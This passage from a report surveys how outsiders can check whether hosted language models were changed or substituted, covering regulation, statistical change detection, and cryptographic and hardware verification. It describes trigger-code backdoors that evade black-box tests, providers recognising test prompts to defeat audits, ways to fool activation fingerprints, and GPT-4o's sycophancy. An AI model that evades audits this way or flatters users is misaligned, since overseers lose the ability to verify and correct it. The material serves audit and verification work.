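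The computing power used for a modification is a poor measure of its effect. Kaplan cites work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Such fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original training. Rewriting a system prompt or switching off a filter requires no training, so an inference host could do both without coming near the compute limit.

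The original developer faces no such limit. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further development by the original provider, including fine-tuning after release, belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. Under the preliminary guidelines, as the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes them, a provider's own modification would have counted as a distinct model above about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The final rule removes that threshold but doesn't exempt updates, because the provider's duties continue throughout the lifecycle.

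Companies that choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to keep their model documentation up to date, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. A separate chapter on safety applies only to models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

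The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to run quick tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each company defines and justifies its own trigger points, which can be based on factors such as elapsed time, training, user access or the computing power spent on each answer. Unlike a trigger tied to planned updates, a time-based trigger could also catch a change the company made by accident.

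If the quick tests, monitoring or serious incidents give cause for concern, the company must look more closely or repeat the full risk assessment. The full assessment is also mandatory before release and under the conditions in Measure 7.6 of the Code. Separately, a company must review its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages these risks, if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework no longer works. The Code's examples of such grounds include safety measures becoming "materially less effective" and material changes in a model's capabilities or tendencies.

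The Code covers models, not the systems built around them, but one of its recitals asks signatories to consider the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as they can foresee these. A provider that loosened its filter might therefore have to reassess its model if the change was large enough to count as material. The Code doesn't specify how many additional harmful answers that would take. It requires a dated changelog for the safety framework, but the changelog records the company's policy and wouldn't list a new filter threshold. Signatories send the framework to the EU's AI Office, so even a diligent company might tell the regulator about a change without telling its customers.

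California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists the report's contents, which include the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and keep it current. They must submit regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk as well, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the scale of harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

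The phrase "version of an existing frontier model" fits retrained weights much better than an edited filter. Developers must also decide whether a modification is substantial before they deploy it, and they may not know at that point. OpenAI, for example, wrongly expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have only subtle effects.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What sets off the duty | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
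| Guidelines on the AI Act | Companies that modify another company's model | Training above a third of the original computing power | Model |
| Code of Practice, transparency chapter | Signatories with general-purpose models | Documentation that has gone out of date | Mainly model |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The company's own trigger points, and material changes in risk | Model, and system where it affects the model's risk |
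| SB 53 | Frontier developers | A new or "substantially modified" model | Model; unclear for system |

None of these rules clearly requires a provider to announce the kernel update or the deleted safety sentence from the example. The new snapshot is the change most likely to need a public report, under SB 53. None of the duties in the table directly covers changes to the surface layer, such as switching models mid-conversation.

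Developers' own practices also focus on new models. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers in their Scorecard repeat their safety evaluations for major releases and publish the results. Anthropic's promise to keep a named model fixed doesn't cover the classifiers and routing around it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, combines elements of the EU Code, SB 53 and existing company policies. Its sections on monitoring after release and updating a model's safety report suggest how a company could build updates into its routine, but they aren't evidence that any company does.

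In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a different test for US federal agencies. He argues that updating an agency's AI system can amount to amending the rule it applies, and that the agency should then have to follow a formal procedure. If an agency used a model to screen benefit claims, for example, an update that changed who qualified could count as an amendment even if it barely moved the logprobs. The test is not current law, but agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in a 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". The test ties severity to a specific decision about people, which a general-purpose provider can rarely do because it doesn't know what its customers use the model for.

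### Checking a scale against harm

Nobody appears to have validated a severity scale for deployed language models against actual harm. Bhagvanthakur had two engineers label the planted changes, and they agreed with the tool on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the tier. This shows the tiers match engineers' judgment, but not that Critical changes lead to more break-ins than Medium ones. Rafael-Palou and colleagues checked whether their score correctly counted the sites with drift, and Narayanan and Nagaraj checked whether theirs picked out the agents they had altered. Kaplan comes closest by tying a measured shift to its cause, a known share of harmful examples in the training data, but that share does not measure harm to users.

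Testing a severity ranking would require a list of past changes, each with some record of what happened to users afterwards and a rank assigned by people who didn't know those outcomes. Providers hold most of these records, and published incidents would be a biased substitute. Harm is also hard to attribute to one update. For example, OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's sycophancy gives no estimate of how many people acted on the model's bad advice.

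## What outside tests cannot establish

Better statistics would let an outside auditor detect smaller changes for less money, but some questions would remain open because she sees only the answers to the prompts she sends, from the accounts she uses, after she begins testing.

### Prompts that nobody sends

A passed test covers only the prompts in it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that tests based only on inputs and outputs are unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss, such as backdoors.

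A behaviour can also be too rare to notice. If a share $p$ of ordinary requests produces it, the chance that an auditor sees it at least once in $n$ requests is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this chance to reach 95%, she needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

requests. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 requests therefore takes about 30,000 requests to find, and an audit with 200 requests has only a 2% chance of finding it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At a billion requests a day, this behaviour would appear 100,000 times daily.

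Seeing the behaviour once doesn't show that it is new, either. By the formula for comparing refusal rates, an auditor would need about 235,000 answers in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

An outside tester may never find a change that depends on one specific input. Suppose a model behaves differently only when a prompt contains a certain eight-letter code. There are about 209 billion possible codes, so a tester who tries 30,000 at random has roughly one chance in seven million of hitting the right one.

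If the provider retrained the model to respond to the code, the training probably shifted weights throughout the model, so logprob tracking might detect that something had changed without revealing the code. If the provider instead added a rule to a filter or router, all other answers would stay the same, and a test that never sent the code would not detect the change.

Jones and colleagues have a partial remedy for rare behaviours. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. Some prompts come closer to producing a harmful answer than others even if none does so during the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The researchers found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

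$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest test prompts. Suppose $Q(100)$ is 0.1% and $Q(1{,}000)$ is 1%. The left side then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in $n$, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should produce the behaviour about 4.6% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for planning but too imprecise to show that a rare behaviour has become slightly more common. The method also requires the tester to define the behaviour in advance and to draw prompts from the same mix that users send. Most of the experiments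 calculated probabilities from logprobs, which many APIs don't provide. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists newer methods for rare events, but some use the model's internal activations, which outsiders can't see.

Outside tests are reliable only if the provider treats test prompts like any others. A provider that can recognise test prompts can defeat any test based on a model's answers, which is one reason to consider the secure hardware that Cai and colleagues recommended.

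### No trusted starting point

When a model's weights are secret, an auditor can compare its answers only with earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses the null hypothesis that the model's parameters are the same as at the first measurement. If the provider had already altered the model by then, the altered version becomes the baseline, and the model will keep passing the test as long as the provider doesn't change it again.

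Change detection is a poor way to check a reseller, because an endpoint that has served a cheap model under the name GPT-5 since it opened will look stable. Fang and colleagues left B3IT, logprob tracking and Stability Monitor out of their comparison of methods for checking resellers because all three compare an endpoint with its own past. A reseller's customer can collect reference answers from the official API, but nobody outside OpenAI has a trusted copy of GPT-5 to check the official API against.

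A missing reference can also hamper an investigation. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

An evaluator who gets access before release can store the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare them with the public model's answers on launch day. Researchers without early access can start an archive at launch, which would give later auditors an earlier baseline, but it couldn't show that the launch version was the one the provider had evaluated.

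Two customers can also get different configurations on the same day. Ristea and Mavroudis mention gradual rollouts, experiments on groups of users, versions for particular countries and policies for particular accounts. Their fingerprint survey used a single American account, so it can't show what other customers received.

If a provider gives a new version to 5% of accounts, an auditor with one account has a 95% chance of missing it, however many requests she sends. She would need 59 randomly chosen accounts for a 95% chance that at least one gets the new version. Volunteers in several countries could pool their results, but they would probably miss a version that the provider serves to a single large customer.

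### False alarms in continuous monitoring

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour. Monitoring all of them at once would require 4,536 comparisons a day, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 45 false alarms daily. At the rate the researchers found, 189 endpoints would have only about one suspected change every two days. Even if the test caught every real change, only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine.

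A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* gives the share of small changes that even the best possible test will miss:

$$\beta = \Phi(z_\alpha - d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that such a variable is below $x$. The strength of the signal, $d$, depends on the size of the change and grows with the square root of the number of requests. This table shows the share of changes missed when $d$ is 3 and when four times as many requests double it to 6:

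| False alarms across 189 endpoints | False-alarm rate per comparison | Missed at $d = 3$ | Missed at $d = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 a day | 5% | 9% | Under 0.01% |
| 45 a day | 1% | 25% | 0.01% |
| 1 a day | 0.022% | 70% | 0.6% |
| 1 a year | 0.00006% | 97% | 13% |

Reducing false alarms from 45 a day to one nearly triples the number of missed changes at $d = 3$. The auditor can avoid most of these additional misses by quadrupling her requests, but then she has to pay for the extra requests at every endpoint every hour.

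Repeating the test only where it has raised an alarm requires less testing. With a 1% false-alarm rate and $d = 3$, a second test on fresh answers would reduce false alarms to about one every two days. The two tests together would catch 56% of changes, compared with 24% for a single test with the same overall false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. The auditor would need fewer than 50 extra tests a day, and about a third of the remaining alarms would be real.

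Retesting works only while the change lasts. The live trial of B3IT counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, so it would not have counted a fault like Grok's in July 2025, which ended after 16 hours.

Repeatedly testing the same stream of data makes false alarms more likely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied companies that use one AI model to grade another's answers and watch for a fall in the scores. Li reran an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each new score, and it eventually raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. A more carefully calibrated detector kept false alarms within the limit but caught a real change only 8% of the time.

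The alternative is to accumulate evidence until it passes a threshold. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as controlling false alarms while keeping the delay before detection short. In the betting test from Richter and colleagues, an auditor who watches one endpoint raises an alarm when her imaginary dollar has grown to $20. If she watches 189 endpoints, waiting for $3,780 at each keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at any of them below 5%. Her money grows exponentially after a change, so this takes only about 2.7 times as long. In the earlier example, where the refusal rate fell from 95% to 80%, she would need about 190 prompts instead of 70. She may need more if the change comes late, because she could lose much of her money before then.

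### Cause, intent and harm

Even a confirmed difference doesn't reveal its cause, because an outsider can't examine the parts of a system separately (*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*).

A change in scores may come from the grader rather than the tested endpoint, because a hosted grader can change too. To detect this, Li has the grader rescore a fixed set of human-scored answers at regular intervals. Since the answers never change, only a change in the grader can shift their scores. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, his method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. When he gave the grader a stricter prompt, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. But if the tested product and the grader both seem to change at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the grader, so it can miss a real decline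 in the product.

Intent is even harder to establish, because a model's answers depend on its configuration, not on why the provider chose it. If an engineer sends requests to a smaller model by mistake, customers get the same answers as if the company had done it to save money, so collecting more answers can't separate the two explanations. Internal messages or prices may help. The gap that Fang and colleagues found between resellers' cheap and expensive tiers suggests a financial motive but doesn't prove one.

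Nor does statistical significance measure harm. With enough requests, an auditor can be almost certain of a difference that no user would notice.

### Contracts that restrict testing

An outsider may also lack permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers in their Scorecard have terms of service that restrict or could restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. Together AI, an inference host, also prohibits benchmarking.

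The figure of six counts one explicit ban and five clauses that a company could interpret as one. An academic who checks whether a model has changed isn't obviously building a competing product, and Chauvin and colleagues published months of measurements of OpenAI and xAI endpoints. But an auditor can't be sure how a provider will read the clause, and the provider can close her account. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. This case shows that providers enforce these clauses, but because the two companies are direct rivals, it doesn't show that providers would enforce them against a university.

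Abraham and Bucknall don't quote any provider's reasons for its clause. The wording suggests that companies want to stop rivals from using a model's answers to build or improve their own products. Security and legal liability are other plausible reasons. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses both as risks developers must manage when giving outside evaluators access. A ban on all benchmarking goes further than these legitimate concerns require.

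Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe-harbour rule that would protect people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, a tester might have to publish her methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. If she could notify the provider after collecting the model's answers, she could still run an unannounced test.

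In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose protecting testers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a developer can end a monitoring project by closing the tester's account, without going to court. Testers would have to disclose problems responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information and obey other laws. Developers could offer this protection before any legislation by publishing permission to test on their websites and promising not to retaliate.

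*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests writing the protection into the agreement between a developer and the evaluators it invites. The agreement would list the permitted activities and say when protection ends. Negotiating this could make evaluations slower and more expensive to arrange, and it wouldn't help an outsider who has only the standard terms of service.

The condition that testers have no commercial purpose could exclude many of the people with the most reason to check, such as companies testing whether their host is serving the model they paid for.

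## Verification with the provider's cooperation

A provider that wants customers to trust its model names can do more than permit outside tests. It can also supply evidence of how it produced each answer. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, found only one defence against dishonest serving that a customer can run alone, Model Equality Testing. The others need the provider to supply something:

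| Method | What the provider supplies | What the verifier does | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying tokens | Its random seed and sampling settings | Predicts each token with her own copy of the weights | The named model and settings produced the text, apart from rounding |
| Activation fingerprints | A short code computed from the model's internal values | Recomputes the code with her own copy | Somebody ran the named model on this text |
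| Secure hardware | A signed report on the software and weights it loaded | Checks the signature and compares hashes | The machine loaded those files, if its chips are sound |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A commitment to the weights and a proof for each answer | Checks the proof | The answer follows from the committed weights |

### Replaying an answer token by token

If a server draws its tokens with a known seed, anyone who runs the same sampling program with that seed gets the same random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues used this in Token-DiFR, released in November 2025.

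Many servers pick a token by adding noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If candidate $i$ has score $\ell_i$ and noise $g_i$, and $T$ is the temperature, the total is

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

With the right kind of noise, this gives each token the same probability as the softmax formula. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through her own copy of the model in one pass, which gives her the scores at every position, and adds the same noise. If she would have picked token $\hat{t}$ and the provider returned $t^*$, the divergence is

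$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

Suppose the temperature is 1, the true model scores "yes" at 2.00 and "no" at 0.61, and the seed adds 0.10 to "yes" and 1.20 to "no". The totals are 2.10 and 1.81, so an honest server returns "yes" and the divergence is zero. A 4-bit copy might score the words at 1.80 and 0.75, for totals of 1.90 and 1.95, so it would return "no". The verifier would record a divergence of 2.10 − 1.81 = 0.29.

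One small divergence could be a rounding error, so she averages over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. An honest provider's tokens match her predictions more than 98% of the time. But a slightly wrong configuration often still matches on more than 95% of tokens, which is why the test needs hundreds of them. These are the AUCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models tested:

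| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, with false alarms under 1% | 8-bit storage of the model's work on earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.922 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Three hundred tokens is about two paragraphs of text. Karvonen and colleagues also report detecting 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens. The text tests mostly failed to detect these weights.

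The seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier who has the weights can check only whether the tokens are as surprising on average as they should be. A provider running a 4-bit copy can defeat that check by adjusting the temperature. This adjustment doesn't defeat Token-DiFR, because it uses the seed to predict particular tokens.

The method requires the provider only to accept a seed from the customer and disclose its sampling code. Estimates of the compute the verifier needs differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite speeds three to five times higher for reading text in one pass than for generating it, so checking an answer would take a fifth to a third as much compute as producing it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, put the figure at about 1%. They equate it with the prompt's share of the total text, which varies from request to request, so the higher estimate is safer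 for planning. Either amount is manageable for a verifier who checks only a sample of answers.

At temperature zero the noise disappears from the formula, so a customer can run the test on an open model without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues ran it on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, checking about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra probably diverged at least partly because they used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, so the scores don't show that either company used worse weights. A dishonest host could pass this check by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

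### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

Little can be learned about the computation from the output tokens, because a slightly altered model usually produces the same tokens. The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token, change even when the token doesn't. But they take a lot of storage. According to *TOPLOC* (2025), the final layer's activations alone take 8,192 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 8B.

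TOPLOC keeps the 128 largest activations once every 32 tokens and encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial. Wang and colleagues report that each record takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the size of the raw activations for 32 tokens. The provider sends these records with the answer, and the verifier runs the same text through her own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the records.

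Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations differently. Both sides multiply their activations, $a$ and $\hat{a}$, by the same random matrix $P$, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few, and the verifier measures the distance between the results:

$$d = \|Pa - P\hat{a}\|$$

This distance detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997 from just two tokens, or 0.985 with false alarms held below 1%. Activation-DiFR also needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models was too coarse to detect quantization. When they trained a separate detector for each model, they could detect 4-bit weights from TOPLOC's records within a few tokens.

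A provider could pass a fingerprint check by writing the answer with a model that uses less compute, running the finished text through the advertised model once, and sending the activations from that run. This could still save compute if the substitute uses very little, because by Karvonen and colleagues' figures, reading the text takes a fifth to a third of the compute needed to generate it. They argue, however, that the extra run would use as much compute as the provider hoped to save. Token-DiFR rules out this method, but the verifier needs the seed as well.

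### Who can hold the trusted copy

For an open model, any customer with a suitable GPU can do the recomputation. For a closed model, usually only the provider can, but it would still benefit from checking its own service. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the server choose 1% of tokens at random from the few highest-scoring candidates, regardless of their scores. Token-DiFR detected it, although detecting one version of the bug required 10,000 tokens and a detection score that gave more weight to rare, large divergences. Anthropic had a similar token-selection fault in 2025, which its benchmarks missed.

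A customer can't rely on a check that the provider runs on itself. The provider could give the weights to an outside auditor, but she would also need the hidden system prompts and seeds, and every additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme with two competing servers. If the servers disagree, a referee repeatedly halves the computation until she finds the first step where their results differ, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. She then has to check only that step. But both servers need the weights, and at least one has to be honest, so the scheme doesn't suit a company that won't share its weights.

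### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't read or alter. Hardware attestation is a signed statement from such a processor about what it has loaded. Cai and colleagues built a model service this way:

1. The processor starts a virtual machine in protected memory and hashes the core of its operating system.
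2. A small program in that operating system checks the rest of the disk against a known hash.
3. The processor opens an encrypted channel to a GPU that has its own protected mode.
4. The inference program hashes the model's weights and checks that the hash still matches the model's name.
5. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one inside the protected area. The processor signs a report that ties the public key to the hashes.
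6. The customer checks the processor's signature, compares the hashes with those of the published software, and uses the public key to confirm that her answer came from that program.

The inference program has to be open source, because otherwise the customer can't know what a matching hash means. The weights can stay secret. The customer won't know what a closed model's hash should be, but she can check whether it has changed since last month, which she could never do with OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`.

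Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Unprotected | Protected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |

The throughput loss on a busy server was small, at about 3%. But the test used a small model on one GPU, while flagship models run across many, and the 3% doesn't include the engineering work. Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in 2026 that the key-management systems a large commercial service would need don't yet exist for AI.

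Some smaller services already use secure hardware. Wang and colleagues mention Phala Network, which runs ordinary packaged applications on protected GPUs, and Atoma Network, which combines attestation with checks on a sample of answers. The large developers don't appear to offer customers an attestation of which closed model answered an ordinary API request. One obstacle is that GPU attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, as Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next*.

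A report covers only what the protected machine measured, so a provider can still change things outside it. A router in front of the machine could send some requests to an ordinary server. Those answers would lack a valid signature, but the customer would notice only if her software rejected answers without one. An outside filter could refuse a request before it reached the model. The provider could also add a new system prompt to each request, and the protected program would correctly sign its answer to a prompt the customer never saw.

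The provider can fix most of this by moving the filter and system prompt into the measured program and including a hash of the model's full input in each signed answer. Every edit to the system prompt would then change the report.

The guarantee also depends on the chip's security. Wang and colleagues warn of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from physical traces such as how long the processor takes to read its memory. Leaked customer text would harm privacy but would not make the attestation false. Leaked signing keys would undermine the attestation itself, because the provider could use them to sign answers from any model. The provider also has physical access to the machine, which gives it more opportunities to attack than a remote hacker has. Attestation is therefore strong evidence against accidents and casual cost-cutting, but weaker evidence against a provider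 willing to attack its own hardware.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. It attaches to each answer a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that prompt. *NanoZK* (2026) points out that because the proof covers the prompt, a provider can't reuse an answer stored from a different question.

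It may seem odd that anyone could check a computation without repeating it. A simpler trick with matrices, which do most of the work in a language model, shows how this is possible. Suppose a server claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry should be 50. The verifier can catch the error without redoing the multiplication by picking a random vector, say (1, 2), and multiplying both sides by it. The left side gives (63, 143) and the right side gives (63, 145), so the claimed product is wrong. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. A wrong product could pass one random check by luck, but it is very unlikely to pass many.

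This check still requires the verifier to have the matrices. In a modern proof system, the provider commits to the weights and intermediate results, then answers random challenges about them. Masking the answers keeps the weights secret.

Generating a proof used to take prohibitively long. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days of computing commitments. That estimate is based on repeating both steps for every token, which newer systems avoid.

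Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, on November 2, 2026. The FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and Solberg reports the figures for his own system in *Sable* (2026). Both developers measured their own systems.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
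| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor thread or core | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Extra work | 72 to 94 times the GPU time for reading the same text | 41 to 50 times the time for computing the same tokens |
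| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Random sampling | Not covered | Covered, with a fixed seed |

The rows on extra work use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable requires less of it. Solberg puts Sable's cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. He also warns that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to prepare a model's commitment, which then covers about 16 million requests.

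Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs a single correct result, which ordinary floating-point software doesn't guarantee. A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version too. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched FlashProve's version at every token. Solberg notes that FlashProve's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. At that rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand tries, so the lack of matches isn't surprising.

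Sable's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But they are different configurations from the originals, so an auditor can't assume that they refuse the same requests.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but accepts some that were not the top choice. Solberg points out that a reply the provider has cut short would still pass. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the system works only with mixture-of-experts models and doesn't hide the architecture. The time a proof takes might also leak information about the weights. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve for Claude.

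Other researchers save time by checking only part of the computation. Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to every intermediate value and then reveal a few along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. Their security argument assumes that different models have clearly different internal values, so it gives the least assurance when the substituted model is a close copy of the original. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports another commitment scheme that adds less than 1% to the provider's time and lets customers check answers without a GPU.

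Song's FlashProve-Next is the most ambitious design. It leaves the ordinary floating-point model in place, commits to its hidden prompts and sampling rule as well as its weights, and proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation were right to within rounding error. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, the chance that $k$ random checks all miss it is

$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 105 checks, the chance that the checks all miss the bad work is $2^{-105}$. Song wants a margin this large because a provider could secretly retry up to $2^{64}$ times until they missed it. Even then, its chance of success would be about $2^{-41}$.

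Under the default settings, however, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, or substitute just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% requires more than six times as many checks. Song, an independent researcher, has tested complete proofs mainly on very small models. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the design is still far from a commercial service.

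### From a safety evaluation to an answer

Even a perfect proof doesn't show that anyone tested the model for safety. If the provider retrains a model after its evaluation and keeps the name, new attestations and proofs will still be valid because they concern the new weights. A customer can discover the mismatch only if the evaluator recorded the tested model's hash or commitment.

A full chain would work like this:

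1. The provider commits to the weights, precision, system prompt, filters, sampling settings and serving software.
2. The evaluator runs her tests on a system that attests to those components or proves its answers, so she doesn't have to take the provider's word for the hashes.
3. She signs a report with the hashes, the results and a hash of her test questions, and publishes it in a registry.
4. The provider attaches an attestation or proof to the answers it sells.
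5. The customer's software checks the evidence and looks up the hashes in the registry.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which the provider and auditor load the model, the test program and the questions into secure hardware, which runs the tests and signs the results for a public registry. Users can then check that they are talking to the audited model. The hardware also prevents the auditor from copying the weights and the provider from seeing the questions and training on them. The researchers tested the prototype with Llama 3.1 on typical audit benchmarks, which shows that the approach is feasible but not that it works for a commercial service with millions of users.

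No regulator appears to have tried the full verification chain. According to Infobae, Anthropic suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models, and that outside evaluators could use it to confirm that they tested the public version.

The evaluator would have to test exactly what the provider serves. Results for a 16-bit model don't carry over to an integer-quantized version, and results without a safety filter don't describe the filtered service. Filters are a particular problem for FlashProve-Next, whose first version excludes outside classifiers. The registry also needs a separate hash for each component, so that a routine software update doesn't make the whole report look out of date.

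The provider could commit to each answer when it sends it, then prove only the ones the customer later chooses to check. If a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, checking 29 at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With FlashProve as it is now, proving one answer in 100 would take slightly less GPU time than having the model read all of the text once. The customer would have to treat a missing proof as a failed one. Otherwise, the provider could blame a technical fault whenever the customer picked a substituted answer.
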